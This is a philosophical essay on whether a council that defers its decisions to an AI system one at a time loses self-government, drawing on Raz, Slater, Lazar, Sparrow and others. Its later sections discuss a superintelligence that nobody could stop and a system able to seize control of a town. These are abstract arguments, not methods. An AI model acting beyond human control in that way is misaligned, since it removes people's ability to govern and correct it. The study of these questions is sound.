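Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, extends the argument to lawmaking in order to reject it. Slater starts from the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to make laws through single-issue legislatures. Each would have about 300 people drawn by lot, cover one area such as agriculture or tax, and replace a third of its members every year. Guerrero argues that these bodies could follow public opinion more closely than elected politicians do. He argues that they could also govern better, partly because a rich interest would gain little by bribing someone with a small influence over one policy area for three years.

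Slater grants all this and imagines an AI system, called Landru, that does better still on both counts. Politicians at first adopt some of its proposals and later stop developing their own. Years later, one of them departs from its guidance, with bad results, and the outraged citizens vote in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically from then on. Slater argues that if responsiveness and good government were all that mattered in a system of lawmaking, people ought to use Landru. Guerrero does not claim that nothing else matters, but someone who denies premise 4 would happily accept the conclusion.

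The outrage is believable. Once a machine's advice is usually better, anyone who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will have to answer to the people harmed. An official who wants to avoid that will defer even when the law doesn't require it.

Slater thinks Landru's society lacks authorization because the public does not itself bring about the decisions that govern it. He compares the public to an employer who has told an assistant to make a wide range of important decisions. The assistant does nothing wrong and may decide just as the employer would have, but the employer can still feel that something is missing. Slater explains this in terms of autonomy, drawing on Ben Colburn's account, in which autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live by those values through decisions that make them responsible for the shape of their lives.

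On this account, autonomy is a property of a long stretch of a person's life or a society's history, and it requires making enough important decisions. Slater infers that the public's role cannot be "a one-time affair", so the referendum that installed Landru would not keep the society self-governing, however large the majority. Slater also requires that the public be informed about the reasons for a policy, so an AI system could draft laws only if it could explain them to at least some people, who could then explain them to the rest.

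This places the loss in the total, as premise 4 requires, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts there is any loss. Slater treats the value of autonomy as uncontroversial and assumes that accounts of personal autonomy also apply to groups. A defender of the view can accept the first point and reject the second. The defender will say that people want to direct their own lives, but most have never wanted to decide drainage policy. The employer's feeling that something is missing may only be the discomfort of getting used to a good assistant.

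### The dispute of November 2026

AI executives publicly reject the idea of handing government over to AI. After the report on Anthropic's employees, the argument turned to who opposed it most sincerely. Mills quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

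*Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei used the same two words about handing governance to AI. He called his view of particular tasks "mixed", giving as examples driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more agency for AI in such work "is clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, sided with him against the slogans.

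The named executives therefore agree that AI should not govern. It is less clear whether Amodei's earlier remarks fit that position, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address them. In a 2024 essay that Mills cites, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in humans, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. He may not have been recommending such an economy, but AI's role in it would be closer to governing than to driving a car.

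Many people who expect a handover do not welcome it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said the consensus rests on a shared intuition that this outcome is inevitable, and he urged his audience to reject it. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, Ball says the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. He told Mills that some people do think the outcome is good. Only they hold the view at issue here, since someone who expects people to stop governing themselves may still think it would be a disaster.

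Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance does not block the argument from victims. If saving lives is a good reason to let AI drive, it is also a reason to let AI decide where ambulances wait, how fast traffic may go and which bridge to close. A council could treat each of its 100 kinds of decision as a task with a measurable result, and hand them all over without voting on whether AI should govern. To block the argument, Amodei would need to say at what point self-determination outweighs saving lives, or that it always does. His statement that society should "never" sacrifice self-determination to efficiency or security suggests the latter. That rule would be demanding, because a council might have to decide where ambulances wait even when AI would save more lives.

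### Many experts or a few systems

The comparison with ordinary life is the weakest part of the view. The woman on her way to hospital relies on thousands of people, many of them rivals, and can ask a second doctor if she doubts the first. A town that defers to AI would be relying on systems that are not people, and might rely on only one or two of them for everything.

Suppose each AI system has a 1% chance each year of developing a hidden fault that spoils all its decisions for that year. If the town uses 100 separate systems, one for each kind of decision, and their faults are unrelated, it can expect about one kind of decision to go wrong each year. Ten or more would go wrong in the same year less than once in a million years. If the town uses one system for everything, the average is still one kind of decision a year, but all 100 go wrong together, about once a century. A town can survive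 a year of bad bus timetables, but perhaps not a year when its water, ambulances, bridges and budget all go wrong.

A council that examined each field separately would find a 1% risk in both cases. So even someone who cares only about good decisions has to look at the deferrals together. That is already a concession for anyone who holds that nothing can be wrong with the total if nothing is wrong with any single deferral.

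Concentration also makes a system more valuable to anyone who wants to control it. Guerrero's legislatures would be hard to buy because each member has so little power, although Slater reports Lachlan Umbers's objection that the wealthy could try to influence the experts who advise the members. Landru has all the power at once, so Guerrero's argument loses one of its main supports when it is extended to Landru. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman similarly write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition between AI companies "helps prevent a concentration of power".

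The town could solve the problem of concentration by buying from 100 competing suppliers, but the council would still govern nothing. The objection about concentration concerns only who receives the decisions and how many each recipient gets, so a defender can accept it and recommend that towns defer just as much but to more systems.

Having people as recipients matters in a different way. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that almost anyone would feel uneasy at being sentenced to prison by a machine, even if the sentence were perfectly just. They suggest this is because people can blame or resent a human judge, who is vulnerable to those attitudes, whereas they can criticise a machine but not blame it. They are unsure how much this matters, and remark that society is not like a marriage. However much it matters, the loss is complete the first time a machine sentences someone, so it doesn't depend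 on the total number of deferrals either.

For a people, though, the number of decisions its members make between them can depend on whom they defer to. Suppose a town has 100 kinds of decision and 100 residents, each the best judge of a different kind. Each resident decides one kind for everybody and defers to neighbours on the other 99. Then an AI system becomes the better judge of all 100, and everyone defers to it. Each resident now defers on 100 kinds of decision instead of 99, which is hardly a change, but the residents between them have gone from making all of the town's decisions to making none.

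When someone defers to a neighbour, a member of the town still makes the decision, which is not true when they defer to the machine. For any one person, the difference between relying on experts and relying on AI is mainly who or what decides in their place. For the town, the difference also affects how much its members decide together, because that amount falls only when decisions pass to something other than a member.

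A defender might answer that rule by the town's experts is not self-government either, since the other 99 residents have no say over the roads. That is partly right, and a real town would want its engineer to answer to an elected council. But the engineer and the doctor depend equally on each other's judgment, and both live with the results. The defender can still argue that a people loses nothing of value when all its decisions pass to something outside it, but ordinary reliance on doctors and engineers is not evidence for that claim. The nearest precedent is a well-run colony, whose inhabitants may have had good roads and honest courts but did not govern themselves.

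## The view that the service conception already limits the total

Someone who accepts that the town has lost something can still defend Raz by arguing that, under his theory, the council should have stopped deferring to AI. They can cite his remark in a 2006 article that we are not fully ourselves if "agents, automata, or superiors" take "too many of our decisions". One decision can't be too many, so the remark must be about a total. Raz offered it in support of the independence condition, which leaves some matters for people to settle themselves even if they settle them badly.

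Specyal (2012), in *Razian Authority and Law*, finds two reasons for that condition in Raz's work. It is good in itself for people to run their lives by their own judgment, and they need practice at relying on themselves because they will often have nobody else to rely on. Both reasons seem to concern a whole life more than any one decision. A man who lets an app choose his dinner still runs his own life and can still make up his mind. If the app also chooses his job, flat, friends and holidays, both are in doubt. The need for practice would matter less if a good AI system were always available, though a town would still want some practice in case the system went down.

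### How the independence condition could cover a whole life

On the reading that would rescue Raz's view, whether a matter meets the independence condition depends partly on how many other matters the person still decides. The council can hand over the bus timetable while it runs everything else, because little depends on the council setting the timetable itself. Once it has handed over many other decisions, deciding about the buses matters more, and the same deferral may fail the condition, so the condition has to be checked again as deferrals accumulate.

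If this is right, the puzzle depends on an ambiguity in "taken singly". Its first premise was that each of the 100 deferrals, taken singly, passes both of Raz's conditions, and its second was that a deferral that passes both is not wrong. If "taken singly" means ignoring the other deferrals, the second premise is false, because a deferral could pass both conditions that way and still be one too many. If it means judging each deferral in light of the earlier ones, the first premise is false, because the later deferrals fail. The council's mistake was to apply the condition to each deferral without counting the earlier ones.

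### Evidence against this reading

Raz states the condition for each matter separately. In a passage Specyal quotes from an earlier article, Raz says that on certain matters it is more important that people decide by themselves than that they decide correctly. This seems to sort decisions by kind, with marriage among those people should make themselves and drug safety among those where being correct matters more. Nothing in the wording suggests that a decision's classification depends on what else someone has handed over.

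The wording does not settle the question, however, because even when people apply a condition to one matter at a time, whether it is met can depend on other matters. Doctors prescribe drugs one at a time, for example, but whether a drug is safe for a patient depends on what she is already taking.

A bigger problem is that Raz did not develop the remark. He did not say how many decisions are too many, or whether people who have gone past the limit should take some back. He gave the remark as a reason for having the condition, and the reason for a rule need not be part of the rule. Legislators might set the driving age at 17 because younger drivers tend to be reckless, but a careful 16-year-old is still not allowed to drive.

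The remark also covers more than authority. Superiors give orders, but an accountant acts on a client's instructions, and a thermostat has no authority over the householder. All three can take decisions that a person would otherwise have made, so someone could lose too many decisions without being under anyone's authority. Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, similarly argues that governments increasingly shape people's lives without commanding them, by acting as employers, monopoly suppliers and large customers. He thought the existing checks on government, designed mainly for legislation and administration, were ill suited to supervising this. A defender of the rescuing reading could reply that the independence condition should take account of every decision a person has given up, no matter who or what now makes it. An app's authority over a woman's diet might then depend on how much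 she leaves to her accountant, which is coherent but far from anything Raz wrote.

Finally, Raz allows that conforming to reason and deciding for oneself may be incommensurable in importance, meaning that neither is more important and they are not equally important either. For example, someone may find neither nursing nor teaching the better career. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for teaching would settle the choice, but often it does not. Where the two concerns are incommensurable, the independence condition is neither met nor failed, and the theory does not determine whether there is any authority.

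This could make a limit on the total much less precise. Suppose the council's first 20 deferrals clearly pass, those from the 61st on clearly fail, and the two concerns are incommensurable for the 40 in between. The theory would not require the council to stop at 30, and nobody could use it to show that going on to 50 was a mistake. More research would not narrow the range, because there would be nothing further to find out.

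So the rescuing reading is hard to defend as an account of what Raz meant. It is more plausible as an extension of his theory, but then it has to fit his view of what people should be testing.

### What the conditions apply to

Raz applies both conditions to the smallest class of matters for which people can establish that the conditions hold. An authority covers a field if both conditions hold for the field as a whole and nobody knows of a smaller part of it where they fail. If people tested each ruling separately, they would have to work out every time whether it was correct, and the authority would save them no effort. A single test of everything might pass a system on its average even if it was very good on roads and very bad on housing.

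In the earlier planning example, the AI system would get 190 of the year's 200 applications right and the council 160. Suppose the council discovers that 20 of them concern listed buildings, and that on those it gets 17 right while the system gets only 12. The system's authority then shrinks to the other 180, of which it gets 178 right and the council 143. By deciding on listed buildings itself and following the system on the rest, the council gets 195 right. The system still makes two mistakes among the 180, but nobody can tell which two, so those rulings also bind the council.

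Under this rule, people check each field separately and do not have to consider the combined effect of deferring in several. Take a retired widow who could let an AI system manage her money, plan her days, or both. The system is better than she is at both. If she hands over only one, she still makes her own decisions in the other and so runs a good part of her own life, which means each field passes on its own. If she hands over both, she may reasonably feel that she is no longer running her own retirement, and that keeping one of them matters more than having both done well. The two together therefore fail the independence condition.

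Raz does not discuss a case like this, and his rule gives a strange result for it. The system has authority over her money and over her time, because both conditions hold in each field and no part of either is known to fail them. But it has no authority over the two fields combined, even though every decision in the combined field is about money or time and the system has authority over each one.

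She presumably ought to keep one of the two fields, but the theory does not determine which. The running test implies that she should keep whichever she would otherwise have handed over second. Two widows with identical lives could then be under different authorities just because one started with her savings and the other with her diary. Letting order decide isn't absurd, since a hotel room goes to whoever books it first, but in Raz's own examples authority varies between people because they differ in what they know or in what they have reason to do.

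She might instead keep the field where the system's advantage over her is smaller. Then an improvement in its investment advice could end its authority over her diary, although nothing about her diary had changed. Letting her choose is the most attractive answer, but it would make the limits of the system's authority depend partly on her say-so, and the service conception is supposed to establish authority without anyone's consent. Raz accepted that consent to a reasonably just government is binding, but noted the familiar difficulty that too few people have given it.

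If an authority covered a field only when no larger class containing that field failed, there would be no authority at all, because every field belongs to the class of everything a person ever decides, and handing over that class would fail. The condition therefore has to apply only to what the person has actually handed over. An authority would then cover a field if both conditions held there, nobody knew of a part where they failed, and they still held for that field together with all the fields already handed over. This is the running test in Raz's vocabulary, although Raz did not propose it. Raz described his account as thin and as relying on very few ideas, and a critic could complain that a theory that gains a clause for each new value can absorb any value.

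A more modest repair would treat how much to hand over as a separate field. It is plausibly more important that a people decides this for itself than that it decides well, so an AI system would have no authority over how far its own authority should extend. This would protect the council's right to choose, but the council could exercise that right by freely choosing to hand over everything.

### The law's claim to regulate everything

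Governments are a real example of authorities that make very wide claims. Raz held that typical legal systems claim authority to regulate every kind of behaviour. Specyal explains that Raz meant that officials make this claim and attribute it to the law. Raz also thought that the claim usually exceeds the authority governments have. In the 1985 essay, he argued that even in a reasonably just state, nobody's moral duty to obey the law extends as far as their legal duty.

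Raz reached this apparent limit on the total by finding exceptions one at a time. Some people know more than the regulator about the matter being regulated. Legislators also write for large numbers of people, so they keep rules simple enough to understand and enforce, and a simplified rule sometimes gives a particular person no reason to follow it. For instance, a ban on watering gardens during a drought might be pointless for someone with a tank full of rainwater.

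A good enough AI system could remove both kinds of exception. It might know more than any expert, and it could give each resident a separate ruling that took the rainwater tank into account. Many of the gaps that Raz found in the law's authority exist because lawmakers have limited knowledge and must use general rules, so those gaps would close as the authority improved. Exceptions under the independence condition would remain, but on the matter-by-matter reading they would depend on the kind of decision, such as whom to marry, and not on the total.

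Specyal argues that officials cannot consistently accept the independence condition and also claim authority over everything, because in almost any society the condition will cover at least one thing that someone does. Specyal proposes that officials claim only supremacy, which means more authority than any competitor. Parents, for example, have more authority over their children than babysitters, teachers or crossing guards do, but they don't need to claim authority over everything their children do.

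This removes the inconsistency but would do little to protect the council. A claim to regulate everything fails if there is a single exception, so an AI system with authority over 99 of the council's 100 kinds of decision would be supreme but not comprehensive. The one kind left to the council might be trivial. The system could also acquire comprehensive authority without anyone claiming it, because the council could confer it in 100 separate votes.

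### What "too many" would count

Applying Raz's remark requires deciding what to count. Three hypothetical councils each started with 100 kinds of decision. The first has kept 60 minor kinds, such as setting the allotments' opening hours. The second has kept only the annual budget. The third has kept one moderately important kind in each of its ten departments. Which of them still governs its town depends on whether we measure the number of kinds kept, their importance, or their spread across departments.

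The council with 60 minor decisions has kept the most decisions, but the number is a poor measure because it depends on how people divide decisions up. A bus timetable could count as one decision or as 400, one for each departure time. A council that had given up most of its power could raise its count by splitting its remaining decisions into smaller ones.

Counting by importance favours the council with the budget. It also fits Raz's concern that people should live by their own judgment, since a few large choices do a lot to shape most lives. But a man might choose his career at 20 and leave everything else to an app for the next 50 years, and it would be odd to call him fully self-governing because that one choice was so important. A limit of this kind would also do a lot of harm, because important decisions are often the ones where a worse judge does the most damage.

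If what matters is having some decisions in each part of life, the council with something to decide in every department does best. The need for self-reliance supports this measure, because practice at setting a budget teaches a councillor little about child protection. But the measure would be a nuisance in areas where people are incompetent and don't mind being so. Few patients, for example, want to help choose their anaesthetic. The measure also requires someone to divide a life, or a town's business, into parts.

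Raz's two reasons for the independence condition therefore support different measures. It would be sensible to combine them by checking whether people still make enough of the important decisions and at least a few decisions in most parts of life, but Raz's remark doesn't specify how much is enough.

A more serious difficulty is that Raz's remark is about individuals. The residents could remain fully themselves in their private lives even after the council had stopped governing, so a defender of the council could say that the remark has no bearing on its 100 deferrals. Applying it to a town requires an argument that a people can also fail to be fully itself, or that taking part in collective decisions is an important part of a person's life. Both claims are arguable, but the remark contains no argument for either.

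### Which losses the theory would detect

Suppose someone has made that argument successfully, and the independence condition can give weight to a town's self-government. Whether a council using the theory would notice a loss then depends on how the loss happens and which test the council applies.

| How the loss comes about | Separate test | Running test |
|---|---|---|
| Each deferral costs more than the last | Not detected | Detected |
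| Costs show up late | Not detected | Detected late |
| Costs fall mostly on others | Detected, unless one more deferral makes no difference | Detected, with the same exception |
| The boundary has no exact place | Not detected | Not detected by the independence condition alone |

When each deferral causes a greater loss of self-government than the last, the running test works as its supporters hope. In the earlier example, the independence condition fails at the 26th deferral, the first at which the loss of self-government exceeds the gain.

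When the costs show up late, the council will go past that point because it wrongly believes the condition still holds. Whether Raz's two conditions hold depends on the facts, so the system has no authority over the 26th field, whatever the council thinks. Placani, drawing on the philosopher Ulrike Heuer, points out that a false belief can explain an action, and may excuse it, without justifying it. Under Raz's theory, the council's later deferrals can therefore count as excusable mistakes, but the council would learn this too late to avoid them.

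The normal justification condition can take account of losses that fall on others, because it is about reasons, and a council has reasons not to harm other towns. In the example of the 1,000 towns, each town that deferred on its buses gained 1 unit but caused a total loss of 10 units across all the towns. A council that counted only its own town's losses had no reason to stop. Once it also counts the other towns' losses, deferring makes it conform to reason less well, so even the first deferral fails the condition. This would be true even if the council gave other towns' losses only a tenth of the weight of its own, since the weighted loss would be about 1.009 units against a gain of 1.

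The exception arises when one more deferral does no further harm. Raz gives the example of a beauty spot where so many people have barbecues that another would make no difference. He thinks nobody then has a reason to refrain, whereas Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. If the country had already lost its transport planners, a town that deferred to AI about its buses would be like one more visitor with a barbecue, and Raz's theory would allow the deferral.

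Raz's example also suggests a remedy. When the government bans barbecues outside a few designated places, the ban might reverse the damage, so each visitor has an obligation to obey. By the same reasoning, a national government could have legitimate authority to limit how much towns defer, because they could not solve the problem separately. Each town's obligation to obey would depend on whether other towns complied. Raz says of a scheme to protect a river that there is generally no point in obeying it if everyone has long since forgotten it. Unless people should settle the right limit for themselves, an AI system might be the best judge of it, and so the legitimate authority over it.

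Even the running test fails when the boundary has no exact location, as in the earlier example. The theory needs more than the independence condition to stop the council here.

### What the town could know

The service conception may supply a suitable limit. Placani quotes Raz's requirement that an authority's subjects be able to know that the two conditions are met. If nobody can tell whether a town would still govern itself after its next deferral, the council cannot know that the independence condition holds for the town's deferrals taken together. The system's authority would then lapse somewhere in the borderline region, before the town had clearly stopped governing itself.

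Placani treats vagueness as an objection to Raz, because people who cannot tell whether following an authority improves their conformity to reason cannot tell whether the authority is legitimate. This weakness is useful to anyone looking for a limit on total deference. The point at which people can no longer tell is also vague, but a council that stopped deferring when it was in serious doubt would probably stop in time.

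Even where nothing is vague, knowing that the conditions hold in each field does not guarantee knowing that they hold in all of them. Suppose the council is 99% sure, for each of 100 fields, that both conditions hold, and that its errors would be independent. The chance that it is right about every field is then about 37%. If 99% is enough for a reliable belief, the council has a reliable belief about each field but not about all 100.

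How much this matters depends on whether the total counts as a field, which Raz did not say. Under the smallest-class rule, an authority has a whole field only if people can know that the conditions hold for it, but it keeps a part of that field unless people know that the conditions fail there. So if the town's entire business is a field, the council should stop when it becomes unsure about the total. If that business is just a collection of 100 fields, uncertainty about the total is no reason to stop.

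Placani also distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means acting as if it were true. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone may believe that a very tall ladder is stable but refuse to rely on it until she has checked, because so much depends on it. A council could similarly believe that all 100 fields pass and still want better evidence before acting on that belief, because losing the ability to govern is a much more serious risk than a bad bus timetable. It would make sense to ask for stronger evidence as deferrals increased, even if the evidence about each new field was as good as the evidence about the first.

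This continual checking is compatible with pre-emption, because a ruling replaces only the reasons that the authority was meant to weigh. When the system sets parking charges, it is meant to take into account congestion, revenue and the shopkeepers' interests, but not the value of the council's making decisions itself. The council can therefore go on considering that value without reopening the question of what parking should cost.

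### Whether the theory would require the total

Legitimate directives are binding, so Raz's theory might require the council to defer on everything, not just permit it to. One answer was that the council could have a duty to follow the system's rulings without having a duty to ask for them. An example in Raz's 1985 essay weakens this answer. Raz imagines using tools at work that could endanger passers-by. He is bound to follow the government's safety regulations because the experts who wrote them are much more reliable than he is, even though he never asked for them. If an AI system published safety rulings on the town's bridges that nobody had asked for, those rulings could bind the council in the same way.

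Raz does leave people some freedom. He compares the law in such cases to a knowledgeable friend. Someone who doesn't want to rely on that friend can sometimes spend time, money and effort working out the problem, or ask another friend. A council could hire enough engineers to judge bridges as well as the system does. But if the system were better than any engineer the town could hire, this freedom would be worth very little.

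Bus timetables are different because they coordinate people. A ruling that the bus leaves at 8.10 gives passengers a reason to be at the stop only if the driver is likely to follow it too. Raz thinks that where a law's purpose is coordination, the reason to obey depends on enough other people obeying, whereas a safety rule applies equally whatever others do. So a timetable that the system published and everyone ignored would not bind the council. The council could therefore keep control over matters of coordination, but not of pure expertise, by never adopting the system's rulings.

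Under the separate test, the theory would permit the town to stop governing itself, and would imply that its council does wrong by continuing to decide matters of expertise. This is a much less welcome implication than that of the original puzzle. A council that insisted on making its own decisions about bridges would be like a workman who ignored safety regulations because he preferred his own judgment. Under the running test, the duty to defer ends where the independence condition fails. If the concerns are incommensurable over some range, the council has no established duty either to defer or to refuse within that range.

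Even the running test might not release the council completely. Raz describes an opponent of nuclear power who considers blocking the roads to a construction site. He thinks this person ought to obey the law, although it may have no authority over them on that issue, because a successful blockade would encourage others to do the same and weaken a reasonably just government's ability to do good. Suppose the council follows the system on 25 kinds of decision and decides that the system has no authority over the 26th, parking charges. If openly rejecting the system's charges would lead bus companies and builders to ignore its other rulings, the council would have a reason to adopt the charges anyway. The same reason could apply to the 27th kind of decision and many after it.

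## The view that self-government is a standing the service conception cannot count

Two women of 40 might spend their money in exactly the same way, though one spends it as she pleases and the other needs her father's signature for every purchase. He has never refused, so the two are equally well off, but the second woman is in the position of a child. Supporters of the third view think a town can lose something similar. On their view, the council gives up a standing through its 100 deferrals, meaning its position in relation to whoever else might decide, and this can happen even if every decision improves.

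Supporters of this view reject premise 2 of the puzzle because neither of Raz's conditions measures the position the town ends up in. They then have to say when the loss of standing begins. If it begins with the first deferral, anyone who trusts a doctor has lost a little standing too. If it begins only once many deferrals have added up, they need to explain how steps that took nothing away could together produce a loss.

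### Kant, Tocqueville and Mill on dependence

In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant described a large part of mankind as lifelong minors, meaning people who cannot use their own understanding without someone else's guidance. He pictured a man with a book to think for him, a pastor to act as his conscience and a physician to prescribe his diet. The man does not need to think as long as he can pay. The guardians who supervise him encourage him to believe that managing without them would be dangerous.

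Kant objects to people who let a book supply their understanding, a pastor their conscience and a physician their diet. His complaint depends on all three together, since someone who defers only to the physician still has his own opinions and conscience. But Kant blames people for their dependence only when they lack courage, not when they lack understanding. A council that defers to an AI system because the system's judgments about bridges really are better than its own is neither lazy nor cowardly. As the system becomes more capable, Kant could blame fewer people for relying on it.

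In *Democracy in America*, completed in 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville feared a mild despotism that would keep some of the outward forms of liberty. The government would cover society with a network of small, complicated rules and look after people like a shepherd with a flock. He thought that subjection in small matters affects everyone every day but never gives them enough reason to resist, so they gradually stop using their own will. He did not think elections would cure this, since people who have lost the habit of running their own affairs are unlikely to choose their rulers well. He even thought freedom less necessary in great things than in little ones, if people could be sure of having one without the other.

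Tocqueville's complaint, like Raz's remark about "too many" decisions, is about the total handed over, but Tocqueville was much clearer about which decisions counted. He would have objected to handing over small ones, such as setting the bus timetable. On his account, a council that kept only the annual budget would have kept the wrong thing.

John Stuart Mill took up the same worry in the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). People often said that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. Mill replied that the despot would also have to be all-seeing, because he would need detailed knowledge of every branch of administration in every district and would have only 24 hours a day to use it. He then supposed that such a ruler existed and asked what sort of people would grow up under him. He thought they would be passive,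 since few people bother to think about public business when their thoughts will have no effect on it. An AI system's attention is not limited as a human ruler's is, so the supposition is less far-fetched than it was in 1861. But Mill's despot runs everything from the start, and Mill did not consider how a people might reach the same condition one department at a time.

All three writers worried largely about what dependence does to people's minds. But suppose the AI system decides everything in the town, while the residents stay as sharp as ever by holding a mock council every Thursday, with real figures and fierce debates. Tocqueville and Mill would have much less to complain about. Anyone who thinks the town has still lost something important must think the loss lies in the town's position.

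### Power that someone uses kindly

The case of the woman who needs her father's signature would interest republicans, in the sense associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit. They hold that a person is unfree if she can do as she likes only because someone more powerful lets her. On Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the more powerful party to take account of other people's interests as those people judge them. Republicans can therefore accept the laws of a well-run democracy, which citizens can challenge and repeal, while objecting to the power of even a gentle slave-owner.

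The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied this to AI. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Researchers who worry about such a future mostly ask how to make a superintelligent system friendly. Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even if these researchers succeeded, because the system could interfere in human affairs whenever it chose, and only its own goodwill would restrain it. Domination depends on what the powerful can do, even if they never want to do it, so people would still be in the position of pets.

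Sparrow considers several ways in which a friendly system might escape this charge. It might interfere only for people's own good, but a benevolent dictator could do that too. It might ask people what they want and carry it out, as a civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks listening is not enough, because citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to stop their rulers, as a last resort by overthrowing them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could stop a superintelligent system.

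The most difficult case for Sparrow is a system whose designers guarantee that it will never want to harm anyone. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that people would still be at the mercy of a system that could harm them if it wanted to, so freedom would require a system that could not develop that desire. He doubts that designers could impose such a limit, and adds that permanently fixing the system's motives would also lock in any mistake about people's interests.

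Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test". Free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, whereas people living under a superintelligence would have good reason to humour it. He concludes that a concern for freedom gives people a strong reason to halt research that might produce such a system, though he allows that in some circumstances they perhaps ought to accept becoming its pets.

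Deferrals matter to a republican when they build up a power that people cannot control, as they might if the town dismissed its engineers and let the system run the payroll, the water and the traffic lights. It then matters mainly whether the council could take its decisions back. The number of deferrals plays no direct part in this argument. A system that could seize control of the town dominates it before the council has handed over anything. A system that drafts all 100 kinds of decision dominates nobody if the council can reject any draft it dislikes, even if it rarely does.

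It also matters who holds the power. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar suggests that a system very likely has power over people itself if it can substantially affect them, could act otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A timetabling program that its vendor can adjust at will fails the last condition, so the vendor has power over the passengers. A republican can then object without settling whether a machine can dominate anyone.

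### Deciding together

Unlike republicans, who object to what someone else could do to the town, democratic critics of Raz object to what the townspeople no longer do. These critics need a value that does not depend on results because, according to *The Perfect Politician* (2024), leading views in political philosophy suggest that democracy may become obsolete if AI can secure better political outcomes.

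Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz starts from a misleading question. Raz asks what could give some people the right to rule others, which assumes that rulers and subjects are different people. In an ideal democracy, people bind themselves, as a football team does when it decides which tournament to enter, or a couple does when they decide where to live.

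The normal justification condition concerns only the content of directives. Hershovitz thinks this makes it a good test for doctors and guitar teachers but a bad one for governments, because a government could pass it while treating its citizens as people whose views did not matter. Patients do not care whether their doctor read the research herself or asked a specialist, as long as she gives them the right treatment, but many people object when a government makes even good decisions behind closed doors.

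Hershovitz gives several reasons for caring about procedure. Governments organize so much of people's lives that anyone with no part in government has less chance to direct their own life. Moral experts are harder to identify than medical ones, so nobody has a special claim to settle moral questions for everyone else. Power may also be a resource, like income, that justice requires a society to distribute fairly. And people who have no say may become resigned and stop wanting what they cannot get. Hershovitz concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right". He does not base this on the idea that voting is a kind of self-determination, which Raz had called the least persuasive argument for democracy.

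The puzzle assumes away one of these reasons. If the AI system is the better judge of every matter, including which youth club should lose its grant, then there is an expert on moral questions after all. The other reasons still hold. A resident who wanted some part in running the town would not be comforted to learn that the machine had better judgment than her neighbours.

Hershovitz does not discuss how deferrals accumulate, but he treats democracy as a matter of degree and accepts that voters delegate a great deal to representatives with more time to study. So a town that hands over its bus timetable becomes slightly less democratic, but its government remains legitimate. His point about organizing people's lives applies much more strongly to a town that has handed over everything. On his account, the case for calling the result wrong therefore depends on how much the town has handed over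 in total.

Hershovitz also thinks that bad results can count against a fair procedure. If it kept producing disasters, it would undermine the autonomy and respect that made it worth having, and he allows that democracy's drawbacks may sometimes outweigh its value. He suspects that he would tolerate worse decisions than Raz would so that people could make them together, but this doesn't settle whether he would accept three more deaths a year in the ambulance example.

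### Whether the residents would still be equals

Lazar holds that justifying power requires justifying what it is used for, how it is used and who uses it. An AI system meets only the first requirement by doing exactly what it should. He illustrates the third with the smartphone software for tracing contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic, for which Google and Apple chose a design that protected privacy but could not assist manual contact tracing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar thinks public health authorities should have made that decision. He thinks it extremely unlikely that an AI system could ever have proper authority to govern, and doubts whether a society that hands over self-government in important domains to computer models "is really a society of equals".

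In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar distinguishes two things that power threatens. If A has power over B, the two presumptively stand in a hierarchy. If A also has power over C and D, the four presumptively do not collectively govern themselves.

For the town, the second complaint, about self-government, is the stronger one. If a vendor controls the system, the residents are plainly unequal to the vendor. But if nobody controls it, the residents are still equal to one another, so Lazar has to regard the machine itself as ranking above them, and Sparks and Jayaram held that a machine is nobody's social superior. The complaint about self-government applies whether or not the machine ranks above the residents, because they are not shaping the terms on which they live.

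When the loss begins also depends on which of the two values is at stake. According to Lazar, people can be social equals if they have an equal opportunity to shape their shared life, even if they do not use it. Collective self-determination requires that enough people do some of the shaping. So residents who could outvote the system at any time but never did might remain equals after they had stopped governing themselves.

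Lazar thinks that any exercise of power by some over others raises a presumptive objection, which good results may outweigh. The objection therefore applies to the first deferral. Its seriousness depends on the power's degree, its concentration and its scope, meaning how much of a person's life it reaches. In the council's case, the scope grows with the number of deferrals. After the 100th, the system that sets the parking charges has no more power over parking than it had before, but it also has power over the residents' housing, streets, buses and youth clubs. The total therefore matters in its own right, although Lazar does not say how much scope is too much.

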